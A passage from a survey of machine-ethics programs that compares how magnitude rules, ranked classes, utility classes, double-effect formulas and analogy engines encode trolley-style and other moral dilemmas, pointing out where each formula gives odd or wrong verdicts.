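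This reading preserves the verdict, but the numbers no longer affect it. The starting k is chosen so that the difference between the two amounts is exactly at the limit (0.9 × 1,000 = 900). Any step up in k then makes the amounts almost equal, and any step down makes them orders of magnitude apart. The same is true for every pair of different amounts. If the second camp held a million people, the program would still find 100 and 1,000,000 almost equal and leave the convoy where it was. One downward step for causal structure would only return k to the limit, which the rule still counts as almost equal. The third method, meant to let very large numbers override a protected value, would never apply.

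The running program may do something else, because the appendix does not include the rules that compute k, the step and the relation. In all the test scenarios most people had rejected the higher total, so none of them required the third method, and the tests could not have shown whether the program does something else.

If k were fixed, the numbers would affect the result again. The rule would treat two positive amounts as almost equal as long as the larger was no more than 1 / (1 − k) times the smaller. That limit is twice the smaller amount at k = 0.5, ten times at k = 0.9 and a hundred times at k = 0.99. A protected value would then raise the ratio required for the program to act. This seems to be what the developers wanted. It is an adjustable threshold rather than lexical priority, under which no ratio would be high enough.

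### Ranking reasons without numbers

Unlike MoralDM, which starts from numbers and makes them coarser, some systems use only a ranking. Dubois and colleagues describe each option by its pros and cons and give each of these a level of importance. They assume that each level is much more important than the one below it. They also assume that a group of reasons is only as important as its most important member, so two equally important cons count no more than one.

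In one example, Luc is choosing between two holidays. The first has beautiful landscapes, a strong pro, but it is very expensive and the airline has a terrible reputation, both strong cons. The second has a tennis court, a pool and a disco, three weak pros, but it is in an undemocratic region, a strong con. The simplest rule ranks option A above option B if A's strongest pro is at least as strong as B's, A's strongest con is no stronger than B's, and at least one of these comparisons is strict. By this rule, Luc should choose the first holiday, because its strongest pro is stronger and the strongest cons are equal.

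The same researchers also give finer rules, the finest of which cancels pros against cons of equal strength. At the strong level, the first holiday has one pro and two cons and the second has one con, so both have a net of −1. At the weak level, the second holiday has three pros and the first has none, so Luc should now choose the second. This result differs from that of the earlier rule, although both rules use only the ranking.

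Counting can break the tie that arises in the switch case when all deaths and rescues share one class. If the encoder lists each person separately, throwing the switch counts as five rescues and one death, a net of 4, while refraining has a net of −4. The counting rule therefore favours throwing the switch, but it still does not let any number of lesser harms outweigh a death.

Dubois and colleagues prove that their finest rule is a special case of Cumulative Prospect Theory, a numerical model that subtracts the weight of the cons from the weight of the pros. Totals can therefore imitate ranked classes if the numbers are far enough apart. With 10 for a strong reason and 1 for a weak one, Luc's holidays score 10 − 20 = −10 and 3 − 10 = −7, so the second still wins. If eleven weak pros were possible, they would outweigh a strong con, and the encoder would need a wider gap. Lexical priority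 therefore differs from a total only when the encoder can't set a limit in advance on the number of small outcomes.

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, use a ranking more narrowly, to decide whether a harm is proportionate to a good, as the doctrine of double effect requires. They criticize Berreby's program for testing proportionality only by counting lives. In their model, a harm is proportionate if it is less important than the good or close to it in importance. For example, setting traps is a proportionate response to cockroaches in a house, but dropping an atomic bomb on the house is not.

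Most options have several good and bad effects, so the relation has to work for groups. The researchers offer two criteria:

- Democratic: every harm is proportionate to at least one of the goods.
- Elitist: every good has at least one harm that is proportionate to it.

In one example, Sam is thinking of stealing a candy, which would lead to both guilt and punishment. Stealing passes the elitist criterion because he considers the guilt proportionate to the candy, but it fails the democratic one because he doesn't consider the punishment proportionate. Buying the candy passes both. Killing the seller fails both, because Sam would go to jail and never have candy again, and neither outcome is proportionate.

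Both criteria fail when a case has more outcomes. Suppose Sam would also feel guilty about killing the seller. Guilt is proportionate to a candy, so the killing now passes the elitist criterion, although the only change is an extra harm. The democratic criterion is better, but it never adds up harms. If one death is proportionate to one rescue and the encoder lists five deaths separately, each is proportionate to the rescue, so the criterion allows five people to die to save one. Bonnemains and colleagues avoid this in the trolley case by treating the five people as a single fact. They concede that they have not explained how to establish the rankings their model needs.

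Giving outcomes class labels does not by itself make a system ordinal. In TPTP's *The Deathly Dilemma*, a self-driving car must go straight or swerve, and students decide who dies. In one part of the exercise, they write moral axioms, and Vampire, a program that derives conclusions from axioms, works out what the car should do. TPTP's *Background Axioms* give it whole-number counts of the people and animals involved, sorted into kinds such as doctors, babies, criminals and dogs. A companion model uses four labels: "Really want to save", "Kinda want to save", "Indifferent" and "Willing to kill". The model turns each label into a score, multiplies it by the importance of the trait, such as age or health, and predicts that the group with the highest score survives. Enough people with the second label can therefore outweigh one with the first. TPTP's *The Lessons* concludes that morals are hard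 to know, formalise, encode and predict.

### Utility classes and hypothetical retrospection

A more recent system, described in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), combines ranked classes with numbers and probabilities. It implements a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome of an action, the agent evaluates whether the decision was a mistake, looking back from that outcome.

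In Hansson's example, an agent can take an apple or toss a coin that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. The holiday is worth more than the apple, but nobody can say how many times more, and offering 1,001 apples instead of 1,000 does not make the apples more tempting. Kolker and colleagues therefore use utility classes, which are sets of utilities arranged in order of importance. Any gain in a higher class is better than any utility in a lower class, and any loss in a higher class is worse. The holiday has a utility of 1 in the first class, and the apple has a utility of 1 in the second.

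| Way it could turn out | Probability | First class (holiday) | Second class (apple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the apple | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss, heads | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss, tails | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The program compares each result of one action with each result of the other, starting from the highest class and stopping at the first class where the two results differ. The better result counts as an objection to the action that led to the worse one. The objection fails if that action had the higher expected utility in the same class or in a higher one. An action is permissible if every objection to it fails. If no action is permissible, the program picks the one whose unobjectionable results have the highest combined probability.

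Winning the holiday is an objection to taking the apple, and it stands because the apple's expected utility in the first class is 0 and the coin's is 0.5. The apple is also an objection to losing the toss, because the apple and losing tie in the first class and the apple is better in the second. This objection can be answered, because tossing the coin had the higher expected utility in the first class. The agent should therefore toss the coin.

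The main test case shows the difference between classes and ordinary numbers more clearly. A student uses an automated library the night before a test. The system could recommend a book that all the other students borrowed, but doing so would use their data without permission. If the system recommends the book, the student reads it with probability 0.6. The student passes with probability 0.7 after reading it and 0.3 otherwise, so the chance of passing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 with the recommendation and 0.3 without it. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out about this use of their data.

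Suppose passing is worth 1. If the others finding out is worth −1, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49, and the system recommends it. At −5, the expected utility is 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below the 0.3 for keeping quiet, so the system keeps quiet. The decision changes at −4.8, but nobody could justify so precise a value. Kolker and colleagues avoid choosing a value by putting the discovery in a higher class than the test result. The system then keeps quiet because any risk of discovery is worse than none.

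### Borders, small harms and remote chances

Sorting outcomes into classes requires drawing borders, and near a border, one more person can change what happens to everyone else. The convoy example shows this when k is fixed at 0.9, signs are dropped, and the lives lost are compared with the lives saved. If the second camp holds 1,000 people, the difference is 900 and the limit is 900, so the program does nothing. If it holds 1,001, the difference is 901 and the limit is 900.9, so the program redirects the convoy.

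A program that compares totals also switches its choice at some point, as the library case shows. But the options are about equally good there by the program's own measure, so it matters little which one it picks. In the convoy case, by contrast, the options differ by 900 lives at the border between classes.

One reply is to replace the sharp border with a zone. In the simplified rules, every pair of options is either "almost equal" or "orders of magnitude apart", and "greater than" does not add a category between them. Dague's original system has two parameters and four overlapping relations, which allow a gradual transition. A program could treat ratios below five as almost equal and ratios above twenty as orders of magnitude apart, and ask a human about anything in between. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the zone has its own borders at five and twenty.

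Closeness is also not transitive. With k at 0.9, 100 is almost equal to 1,000 and 1,000 is almost equal to 10,000, but 100 and 10,000 are orders of magnitude apart. A program that compares options in pairs can therefore reach different results depending on which pairs it compares. Bonnemains and colleagues rule this out by requiring proportionality to be transitive, but this leads to a worse result. Losing $101 is close to gaining $100 and so proportionate to it, losing $102 is close to losing $101, and after enough steps a loss of $10,000 is proportionate to a gain of $100.

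Lexical priority is harder to defend when many small harms are weighed against one large one. If death is in the first class and a broken leg in the second, a program must prevent one death rather than a million broken legs. Some people accept this, and more would accept it if the smaller harms were mild headaches. Many find adding up the harms just as hard to accept, because if a headache counts even a ten-thousandth as much as a death, 10,001 headaches outweigh the death. The intuition that no number of mild headaches can outweigh a death is the best argument for having at least one absolute border.

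There is no natural gap between grave and trivial harms. Automotive IQ's *Car safety* lists four classes of severity in the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262: no injuries (S0), light to moderate injuries (S1), severe injuries that the victim will probably survive (S2), and injuries that are fatal or leave survival uncertain (S3). Suppose an encoder gave the more severe classes lexical priority and drew the line between S2 and S3 at an even chance of survival. One person with a 51% chance of dying would then take precedence over 1,000 people who each have a 49% chance, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.51 in the first case and 490 in the second.

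A defender of lexical priority can answer that the encoder chose the classes badly, and that both injuries belong in the first class because both threaten life. But then a 5% chance of dying seems to belong there too, and so does a 1% chance. Almost everything a machine does carries some risk of death, so the first class would contain nearly everything.

Utility classes with probabilities run into the same difficulty from the other direction, because an outcome in a higher class decides the choice however improbable it is. In the library case, suppose the chance of discovery falls from 0.05 to one in 10,000. If discovery is worth −5, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.5395 against 0.3, and the system should clearly recommend it. If discovery is in a higher class, the system still does not recommend the book, and would not even at one in a billion. In the coin case, someone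 following the procedure would give up an apple a day for life in return for a minute chance of the holiday. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and that expected utility "clearly has a part to play."

Two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk of a top-class harm, so the lower classes would hardly ever affect the choice. A robot choosing between two routes would take the one with the slightly lower risk of a fatal accident, regardless of its other effects.

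The usual remedy is for the program to ignore a harm whose probability falls below a threshold. Kolker and colleagues note that the right threshold is open to debate, and that one which rises with the expected benefit soon turns into an elaborate form of utilitarianism. Thresholds also miss harms that accumulate. If a machine ignores any risk of death below one in 1,000, it could take 10,000 actions that each carry a risk of one in 2,000. Together, those actions would cause five deaths on average, though none of them reaches the threshold. A designer could apply the threshold to the whole series of actions, but would then have to decide which actions belong to the series.

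Engineers who use severity classes treat them as one factor among several. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that a hazard's rating under the standard depends on how severe the injury would be, how likely people are to be exposed to the hazard, and how well a driver could control it. Severity has its own classes, but even an injury in the top class does not determine the rating alone. This avoids the problem with remote chances, but it also lets a low enough probability offset a death, which is the kind of trade-off that people with protected values refuse to make.

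## Encoding whether a death is a means or a side effect

Totals, dominance and ranked classes cannot distinguish the push from the switch, because they use the causal graph only to work out who lives and who dies under each option. Many philosophers think that two options with the same deaths can still differ morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Even if both are certain to kill the same number, many people judge that only the tactical bomber may go ahead. To reproduce this judgment, a program has to check whether the deaths lie on the causal path from the action to its goal, as they do for the terror bomber but not for the tactical bomber.

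The doctrine of double effect turns this difference into a rule. Its origin lies with Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence if they aim only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. The philosopher Joseph Mangan gave the doctrine a standard form in 1949. An action with a good and a bad effect must meet four conditions:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
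2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

The fourth condition keeps the doctrine from permitting too much. A doctor cannot justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine because the death was only a side effect. Most plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to look for a less harmful alternative.

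### The doctrine as a formula

In 2016 Bentzen gave a logical formula that is true exactly when the doctrine permits an action. Lindner and colleagues built a version of the formula into HERA, which evaluates it on the same causal agency models it uses for the utilitarian and Pareto principles.

The formula needs a test for whether y is a but-for cause of z, meaning that z would not have happened without y. The program first checks that both hold under the chosen option. It then replaces the equation for y with one that sets y to false, leaves the agent's choice and every other equation unchanged, and solves the model again. If z no longer holds, y was a but-for cause of it. A consequence of an action is direct if the action itself is a but-for cause of it.

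With u for utility, the formula comes to this:

```
Action a is permissible if and only if

1. u(a) ≥ 0
2. u(c) ≥ 0 for every c that the agent intends by a
3. u(c) > 0 for at least one c that the agent intends by a
4. no c with u(c) < 0 is a but-for cause
   of any d with u(d) > 0
5. the utilities of a's direct consequences
   add up to more than 0
```

The second and third conditions split Mangan's second condition in two. As before, "the five do not die" counts as a consequence.

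Lindner and colleagues did not model the push, but a reader can apply their formula to it by hand. Let a1 stand for throwing the switch or pushing the man, c1 for the death of the one, and c2 for the death of the five. Without the intermediate variable for the trolley stopping, the two cases differ in a single equation:

```
Switch               Push

c1 := a1             c1 := a1
c2 := not a1         c2 := not c1
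```

The utilities are the same as before, and the action itself has a utility of 0. In both cases the bystander intends the action and the survival of the five.

| Condition | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The act is not bad | 0, met | 0, met |
| 2. Nothing bad is intended | met | met |
| 3. Something good is intended | the five live, met | the five live, met |
| 4. No bad means: set c1 to false, keep a1 true | the five still live, met | the five die, violated |
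| 5. The direct consequences are good overall | −1 + 5 = 4, met | −1 + 5 = 4, met |
| Verdict | permissible | forbidden |

In the push case, removing the man's death brings back the five deaths, so his death is a means to saving them. In the switch case, removing the death on the side track doesn't affect the five, because the trolley has still left their track. The formula flags the push even though the encoder didn't include the man's death in the bystander's intentions. But the result depends on how the encoder writes the equation, and would be different if the man's weight stopped the trolley instead of his death.

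The fourth condition does not depend on how many people the push would save. If a million people stood on the main track, setting c1 to false would still kill them, and the formula would still forbid the push. Traditional Catholic applications of the doctrine are absolute in the same way. In secular versions, killing as a means may only need a stronger justification than killing as a side effect. An encoder could multiply any harm that serves as a means by ten. Counting one unit per life lost or saved, the program would then forbid pushing one man to save five (−10 + 5 = −5) but permit it to save twenty (−10 + 20 = 10). *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning* (Rothfus, 2025) offers a general framework for such disagreements, representing trolley cases as structural causal models in which consequentialists and followers of double effect share one decision rule and differ only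 over its inputs.

The formula also evaluates each option without comparing it to the others. Suppose the bystander could sound a siren that clears both tracks. Throwing the switch would still meet all five conditions, so the formula would permit killing one person when the bystander could have saved everybody. A program would need a further condition to make the agent look for the less harmful option.

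Refraining is harder to judge. For the switch case, Lindner and colleagues mark the doctrine as not applicable to refraining in their table of verdicts, but conclude in their discussion that it permits refraining. Their printed formula would forbid it. In their model refraining influences nothing, so the bystander cannot intend any good consequence by it, and the third condition fails. A program that applied the formula literally to the push case would forbid both pushing and standing by.

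### A lie as a bad means

The same test works where nobody dies. In the case of the care robot that lies to Mr. Smith about the junkyard, the good outcome lies at the end of a chain:

```
c1 := a1      Mr. Smith holds a false belief      -1
c2 := c1      he is motivated
c3 := c2      he exercises
c4 := c3      he is healthy      +5     (not c4: -5)
```

The robot intends only Mr. Smith's health. Lying in itself has a utility of 0, and the consequences add up to 4, so four of the five conditions hold. To test the remaining condition, the program sets c1 to false while the robot still tells the lie. Without the false belief, Mr. Smith has no motivation, does not exercise and does not become healthy. The false belief is therefore a means to his health, so the formula forbids the lie, although both the utilitarian principle and the Pareto principle permit it.

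An encoder who thinks lying is wrong in itself can move the −1 from the false belief to the action. The first condition then fails instead of the fourth. The verdict stays the same, but the robot would give Mr. Smith a different explanation.

The formula is stricter in one respect than the doctrine it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that harm can be an acceptable means, as when a surgeon amputates a limb to save the patient's life. But if c1 stands for losing the limb and c2 for the patient's death, the equations are c1 := a1 and c2 := not c1, exactly as in the push, so the formula forbids the operation. The morally important difference is that the person who loses the limb is also the one who survives, and the model cannot represent this because it does not include people.

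### Deriving the path from facts about the world

In the push encoding, a person wrote down that the five die unless the man dies. The event-calculus program by Berreby and colleagues works this out from a description of the scene that contains no ethics. The description consists of conditions, such as "the train is on section 2", and events that begin or end them. Berreby and colleagues distinguish actions, which need an agent, from automatic events, which occur whenever their preconditions hold, unless another event takes priority.

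The trolley moves by automatic events. It rolls from one section of track to the next, but if it is on the same section as a group of people, it hits them, which kills them and stops the trolley. A collision takes priority over rolling on.

The program then traces two relations through the resulting history. One of them, the consequence relation, links an event to the conditions it brings about, and a condition to the events that required it and occurred. These links form chains, so the collision on the side track is a consequence of throwing the switch.

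Saving someone requires a second relation, because the death that the agent averts never happens and so cannot be a consequence of anything. One event prevents another if three things are true:

1. It ends a condition that the other event needed, either directly or at an earlier point in the chain leading to it.
2. All the other preconditions of the prevented event hold.
3. The prevented event does not occur.

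Under the second condition, a bystander gets no credit for stopping a collision with five people who had already left the track. The third condition covers cases where the collision still happens in another way. The program can follow links between events and conditions that never came about, so it does not need to simulate what would have happened without the action.

The encoding contains no ethics until this point, where a rule classifies an event as undesirable if it ends a right. A push does not itself end a right, so it meets the requirement that the act be good or indifferent, but the collision that follows is undesirable.

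Berreby and colleagues then merge the conditions on means and intentions, reasoning that anyone who uses an event as a means also intends it. The rule that decides the push case makes an action impermissible if it leads to an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event.

The train starts on section 0 of the main track, the five are on section 4, and one person is on section 3 of the side track. The program produces these histories:

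| Time | The agent throws the switch | The agent pushes the man |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the train moves to side section 0 | the man lands on main section 2; the train rolls to section 1 |
| 1 | it rolls to side section 1 | it rolls to main section 2 |
| 2 | it rolls to side section 2 | it hits the man and stops |
| 3 | it rolls to side section 3 | |
| 4 | it hits the one person | |
| What prevents the collision with the five | throwing the switch | the collision with the man |
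| Verdict | permissible | impermissible |

Throwing the switch meets all three conditions for preventing the collision with the five. It ends the train's presence on the main track, the five are still standing there, and the train never hits them. The death on the side track prevents nothing, because the train it stops was no longer heading for the five. In the push case, the collision with the man, not the push itself, stops the train, and that collision is undesirable. Throwing the switch is therefore the program's only solution.

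Oddly, the printed solution also has the train roll forward along the main track at time 0, so at time 1 it is on both tracks. The program then cancels the train's next move on the main track, and the train continues only on the side track.

The same program checks proportionality by counting people. An action fails if it causes an undesirable event that involves more people than an undesirable event it prevents, so throwing the switch becomes impermissible if the groups on the two tracks are swapped. Sacrificing one person to save another passes this check, but it fails the fifth condition of the HERA formula, because −1 + 1 is not more than 0. Because the check compares events in pairs without adding them up, an action that caused five separate deaths to prevent one would pass, as it did under the democratic criterion of Bonnemains and colleagues.

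The rule about means has four versions, because an agent can do harm by causing something bad or preventing something good, and can do good by causing something good or preventing something bad. As printed, the two versions about preventing something good can never apply. They require the good event to be prevented and also to have effects, but an event that does not occur has no effects. The program could therefore miss an agent who blocks one person's rescue as a means to something else. This does not affect the verdicts on the trolley cases, where the harm is always a collision.

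In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018), Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia extend the model to plans in which the agent can also omit an action. They count an omission only when the agent could have acted. They also distinguish causing an automatic event from enabling someone else's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action but Pat causes the harm.

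### Representing what the agent intends

In HERA, the encoder lists what the agent intends, whereas Berreby's program counts anything that serves as a means as intended. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use their deontic cognitive event calculus, which extends the event calculus with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do.

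They argue that ordinary logic handles states such as knowledge and intention badly. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but doesn't know that Moe is the killer, and Moe does own the knife. Ordinary logic allows "Moe" to replace "the owner of the knife" anywhere, so the detective must know that Moe is the killer, which contradicts the assumption that he doesn't. A special operator for knowledge blocks the substitution, and an operator for intention can do the same.

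In this version of the trolley cases, a trolley is heading for two people and can be stopped only in a way that kills a third. The program starts from a stated obligation to save the two. It infers that the agent intends to save them because the agent knows the situation, has this obligation and believes it has the obligation. The program then checks that the action is not forbidden, that its net benefit is above a threshold, that the agent intends something good and nothing bad, and that the harm is not a means.

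Each death counts as −1 and everything else as 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Two people die without the action and one dies with it, a gain of 1. The printed formula does not quite produce this result, because it adds up only the states that the action begins or ends, which leaves out deaths that the action prevents. The comparison requires simulating each case with and without the action, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did. Each simulation took about a second or less.

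This program's test for a means also differs from HERA's. HERA removes the death but keeps the person, whereas this program removes every statement that mentions the person. If the third person had not been on the side track, throwing the switch would still have saved the other two, so the program classes the death as a side effect. If the third person had not been there to push, nothing would have stopped the trolley, so the program classes the death as a means.

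This helps with what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Someone who pushes the man could say that they needed only his body in the way and would have been delighted if he had survived. Removing the man from the graph, rather than only his death, rules out this excuse. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a similar change to the doctrine itself. He argued that harm is more objectionable when it comes from deliberately involving a person in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, even if the harm to them does not.

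Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that removing whole objects is a crude test. If someone hits a window with a bat, the test checks whether the hit was the means of breaking the window by removing both the bat and the window. The window then does not break, but this is trivial because it no longer exists.

The explicit intentions made no difference to their trolley verdicts. The switch and the push differed only on the causal condition, which doesn't use intention. Their case for representing intention separately rests on a different example. Two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. The second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The actions, deaths and causal paths are the same, but only the first car complies with the doctrine. An inference from the causal path would treat both cars alike, because the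 dog's death is not a means to anything in either case. HERA could distinguish them only if someone added the dog's death to the second car's intentions.

A program also cannot infer intentions from utilities alone. Winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know they are unlikely to succeed.

Representing intentions separately from the causal path also allows versions of the doctrine that a program cannot express if it infers intentions from the path. Under the philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, harm may serve as a means as long as the agent does not intend it. Berreby's program cannot express this because it treats every means as intended. In the calculus of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, an encoder could drop the causal condition and keep the one on intentions. But the program infers only that the agent intends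 to save the two people, so without the causal condition it would permit the push. To forbid the push, it would need another rule to infer which means an agent intends from the agent's ends.

The dog example also invites an objection, because the second car did what anyone would have wanted when its only alternative was to hit a person. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon and others hold that a bad intention shows what is wrong with an agent's reasoning but does not make an otherwise permissible action impermissible. On this view, the car needs repair, but hitting the dog was still the right choice. I think a program that chooses between actions can ignore the intention unless it will also affect what the car does next, and in that case the later outcomes can be encoded directly.

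 Intentions matter more clearly when the question is whether to trust the car in future.

Checking intentions also requires access to the system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that nobody can verify a complete black box, where only inputs and actions are visible. Asking such a system about its intentions means relying on its answers being true. They therefore require a system to expose at least what it intends and what it treats as prohibited. A planning program with an explicit goal can do this easily, but a system that only maximises a reward needs additional structure. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) notes that researchers have also used the same calculus to model virtue ethics and akrasia, which is giving in to temptation against one's own moral principles. The paper also argues that the calculus needs new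 methods of automated proof.

### The psychological counterpart

The legal scholar John Mikhail believes that people do something similar without noticing. *Universal moral grammar* (2007) models moral psychology on the study of language. Speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rules, and Mikhail looks for similarly hidden rules behind moral intuitions. According to *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, the theory must go beyond listing people's intuitions and provide principles that generate every possible intuition and assign a structural description to each.

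A structural description serves as an encoding. It breaks a story down into acts, circumstances and intentions, and the rules apply to the result. Kuhnert and colleagues summarise two of the rules. One prohibits intentional battery (the legal term for unlawful physical contact) as a means, and the other uses double effect to evaluate battery that occurs as a side effect. The push involves battery as a means and the switch involves it as a side effect, so the rules separate the two cases much as the HERA formula does. Mikhail's account uses some formal notation, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord judge it not formal enough to automate. It is also a theory of how people judge, and people could share a rule that has no good justification.

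### Whether the distinction is morally basic

Many critics of double effect accept that the push is worse than the switch but doubt that the difference between means and side effects explains why. The philosophers Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre argue that the doctrine depends mainly on its vague proportionality condition. Once someone states why a particular harm is acceptable, that reason is what justifies it. For example, international humanitarian law requires attackers to take precautions, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to move civilians under their control away from military targets where feasible. A tactical bomber who ignored these duties would act wrongly even if every civilian death was a proportionate side effect, and none of the formulas above includes these duties.

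Another doubt is that people's moral judgments may affect what they regard as intended. Suppose one person diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a worker, and another diverts a trolley away from five people and onto one. People may be inclined to say that the first person intended the worker's death but the second did not intend the death of the one, although the causal structure is the same in both cases. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If the moral verdict partly determines what counts as intended, the doctrine cannot use the intention to explain the verdict.

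A but-for test avoids this bias once the graph exists, but an encoder who lists the agent's intentions is still open to it. The test classes the worker's death as a side effect in both cases, and the wildflower case fails on proportionality instead.

In *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Moschella (2023) argues that critics have separated the doctrine from the natural law tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, which explains its purpose, and have misread the proportionality condition. This may answer the critics, but it makes the doctrine harder to encode, because five conditions on a graph would then leave out the natural law theory needed to interpret them.

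Alexander's *The Means Principle* defends a version that fits a causal graph better. It forbids achieving good results by using other people's bodies, labour, talents or rightful resources without their consent. Whether an action is permissible depends on the causal structure, not on anybody's state of mind, so the encoder can leave out intentions. The principle also does not forbid the amputation, since the patient consents. But the encoder has to record who owns what and who has agreed to what.

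Neither the graph nor the principle explains why using people should be worse than harming them as a side effect. To explain it, Walen originally proposed imagining the scene without the person who would be harmed, which is also how Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program tests for a means. If the side track were empty, the bystander would be free to save the five, so the claim of the person standing there restricts what the bystander could otherwise do. If there were no man on the bridge, the bystander could not save the five. The man's claim not to be pushed takes away no option the bystander would have had without him, so it is harder to override.

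Walen later stopped using this imagined comparison to determine what the agent is free to do, but he kept the idea that claims against being used do not restrict others in the same way. One critic objects that Walen's way of explaining away a counterexample is arbitrary and would also justify the push. In reply to a separate critique, Walen accepts the objections to his earlier work but rejects them as objections to his more recent account.

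## Comparing a new dilemma with cases already judged

People often agree about a particular case even when they disagree about moral principles. For example, many supporters and critics of double effect agree about whether it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. Some researchers therefore don't give their programs a fixed rule. Instead, the programs store dilemmas that people have already judged, find the one whose encoding is most similar to that of the new dilemma, and apply the same verdict.

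Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, give psychological reasons for this approach. People judge moral cases quickly, often justify their judgments only afterwards, and learn many of their norms from their culture's stories. Firm rules, by contrast, can be brittle and contradict one another.

### Aligning two cases

The approach relies on structure mapping, a theory of analogy by the psychologist Dedre Gentner. It holds that two situations are analogous if the same relations hold between their parts, whatever the parts are. A program called the Structure-Mapping Engine applies the theory to encoded cases. It pairs items in the solved case with items in the new one, giving priority to pairings that preserve connected relations, such as a choice that causes a death, over pairings that share only isolated features. It then gives the pairing a similarity score. If the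 solved case contains a statement that the new case lacks, the engine rewrites that statement using the paired items to produce a candidate inference, which is a guess about the new case.

MoralDM has a module that works this way, alongside the rules that compare magnitudes. Dehghani and colleagues use it to carry a verdict from the traffic-funds case to the famine convoy. With both cases written in the same vocabulary, the pairing looks like this:

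| | Traffic funds (solved) | Famine convoy (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | transfer the funds | order the convoy to the second camp |
| Not acting | do nothing | do nothing |
| Acting causes | 50 people in the first area die | 100 people in the first camp die |
| Acting causes | 200 people in the second area live | 1,000 people in the second camp live |
| Not acting causes | the 200 die | the 1,000 die |
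| Decision | do nothing | *do nothing (candidate inference)* |

Here, money and trucks have the same place in the causal graph, though they otherwise have little in common. The convoy case has no decision yet, so the engine supplies one.

MoralDM accepts this inference only if it passes three tests, which Dehghani sets out:

- The similarity score is above 0.45.
- Both cases have the same magnitude relation between their utilities.
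- If the agent's intention in the solved case had moral value, so does the intention in the new one.

An Iranian story shows why the test on intentions is needed. The champion wrestler Pourya Vali hears his young opponent's mother pray that her son will win and buy a house with the prize, and he has to choose between his reputation and her happiness. Dehghani wrote one variation about table tennis, which changes only surface details. In another, the mother wants the prize money for expensive clothes, so losing on purpose no longer helps someone in need.

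The similarity threshold is less well founded. Dehghani chose it by trying values from 0.35 to 0.6 on four cases from the test set. In the dissertation, the convoy's closest match is the plant-funding case, with a score of 0.474. At 0.5, the next value Dehghani tried, the program would have rejected the match.

MoralDM compares the new dilemma with every solved case and picks the option supported by the largest number of accepted analogies. If the rules give a different verdict, MoralDM follows the rules. Analogy gives no verdict when the library of solved cases is empty, so in Dehghani's experiments MoralDM solved the first cases with its rules and stored the correct solutions as precedents. Precedents obtained this way can extend the rules to new cases but cannot correct them.

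### Rejecting a misleading match

The two restaurant bomb cases are harder. They look almost the same, but most people accept throwing the bomb at one guest to save nine and reject throwing a guest onto the bomb. Blass and Forbus encode the cases with these facts:

| | Throw the bomb | Throw the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Acting violates a protected value | yes | yes |
| Doing nothing violates a protected value | yes | yes |
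| Either option affects a significantly larger group | no | no |
| The agent is directly responsible for acting | yes | yes |
| The agent is directly responsible for doing nothing | no | no |
| Acting prevents a bad outcome | yes | yes |
| The harm is the means of preventing it | **no** | **yes** |

Suppose the program has solved the case of throwing the bomb and now has to judge throwing the guest. The engine pairs the two throws, the two groups of nine and the two victims. It then produces the candidate inference that the agent should throw the guest. But it also carries over the justification, which includes the statement that the harm is not a means. This contradicts what the program has already established about the new case, where the harm is a means, so the consistency check rejects the whole match and the program tries the next best one.

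With this check, the program in the experiment could give the right answer or no answer, but never a wrong one. That guarantee holds only if the program has the morally decisive fact before it starts comparing.

### Merging cases into generalisations

A program with a large library cannot align a new dilemma with every stored case. Blass and Forbus use a faster search that first compares the overall content of the cases and then aligns at most the three most similar. But the first comparison is sensitive to surface detail, so for a case about a bomb in a restaurant, the search retrieves the other restaurant bomb case, which has the opposite verdict.

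Their remedy is to merge similar cases. When a solved case arrives, the program finds the stored case or generalisation most like it. If the two are similar enough, the program merges them, replaces items that differ with abstract ones, and records how often each fact has held. Suppose it merges the bomb thrown onto the patio, the switch case, and a case in which destroying a torpedo saves six soldiers but kills three others elsewhere:

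| Fact | How often it holds |
|---|---|
| The threat is a bomb | 1 in 3 |
| The threat runs on rails | 1 in 3 |
| Acting prevents a bad outcome | 3 in 3 |
| The harm is a side effect | 3 in 3 |

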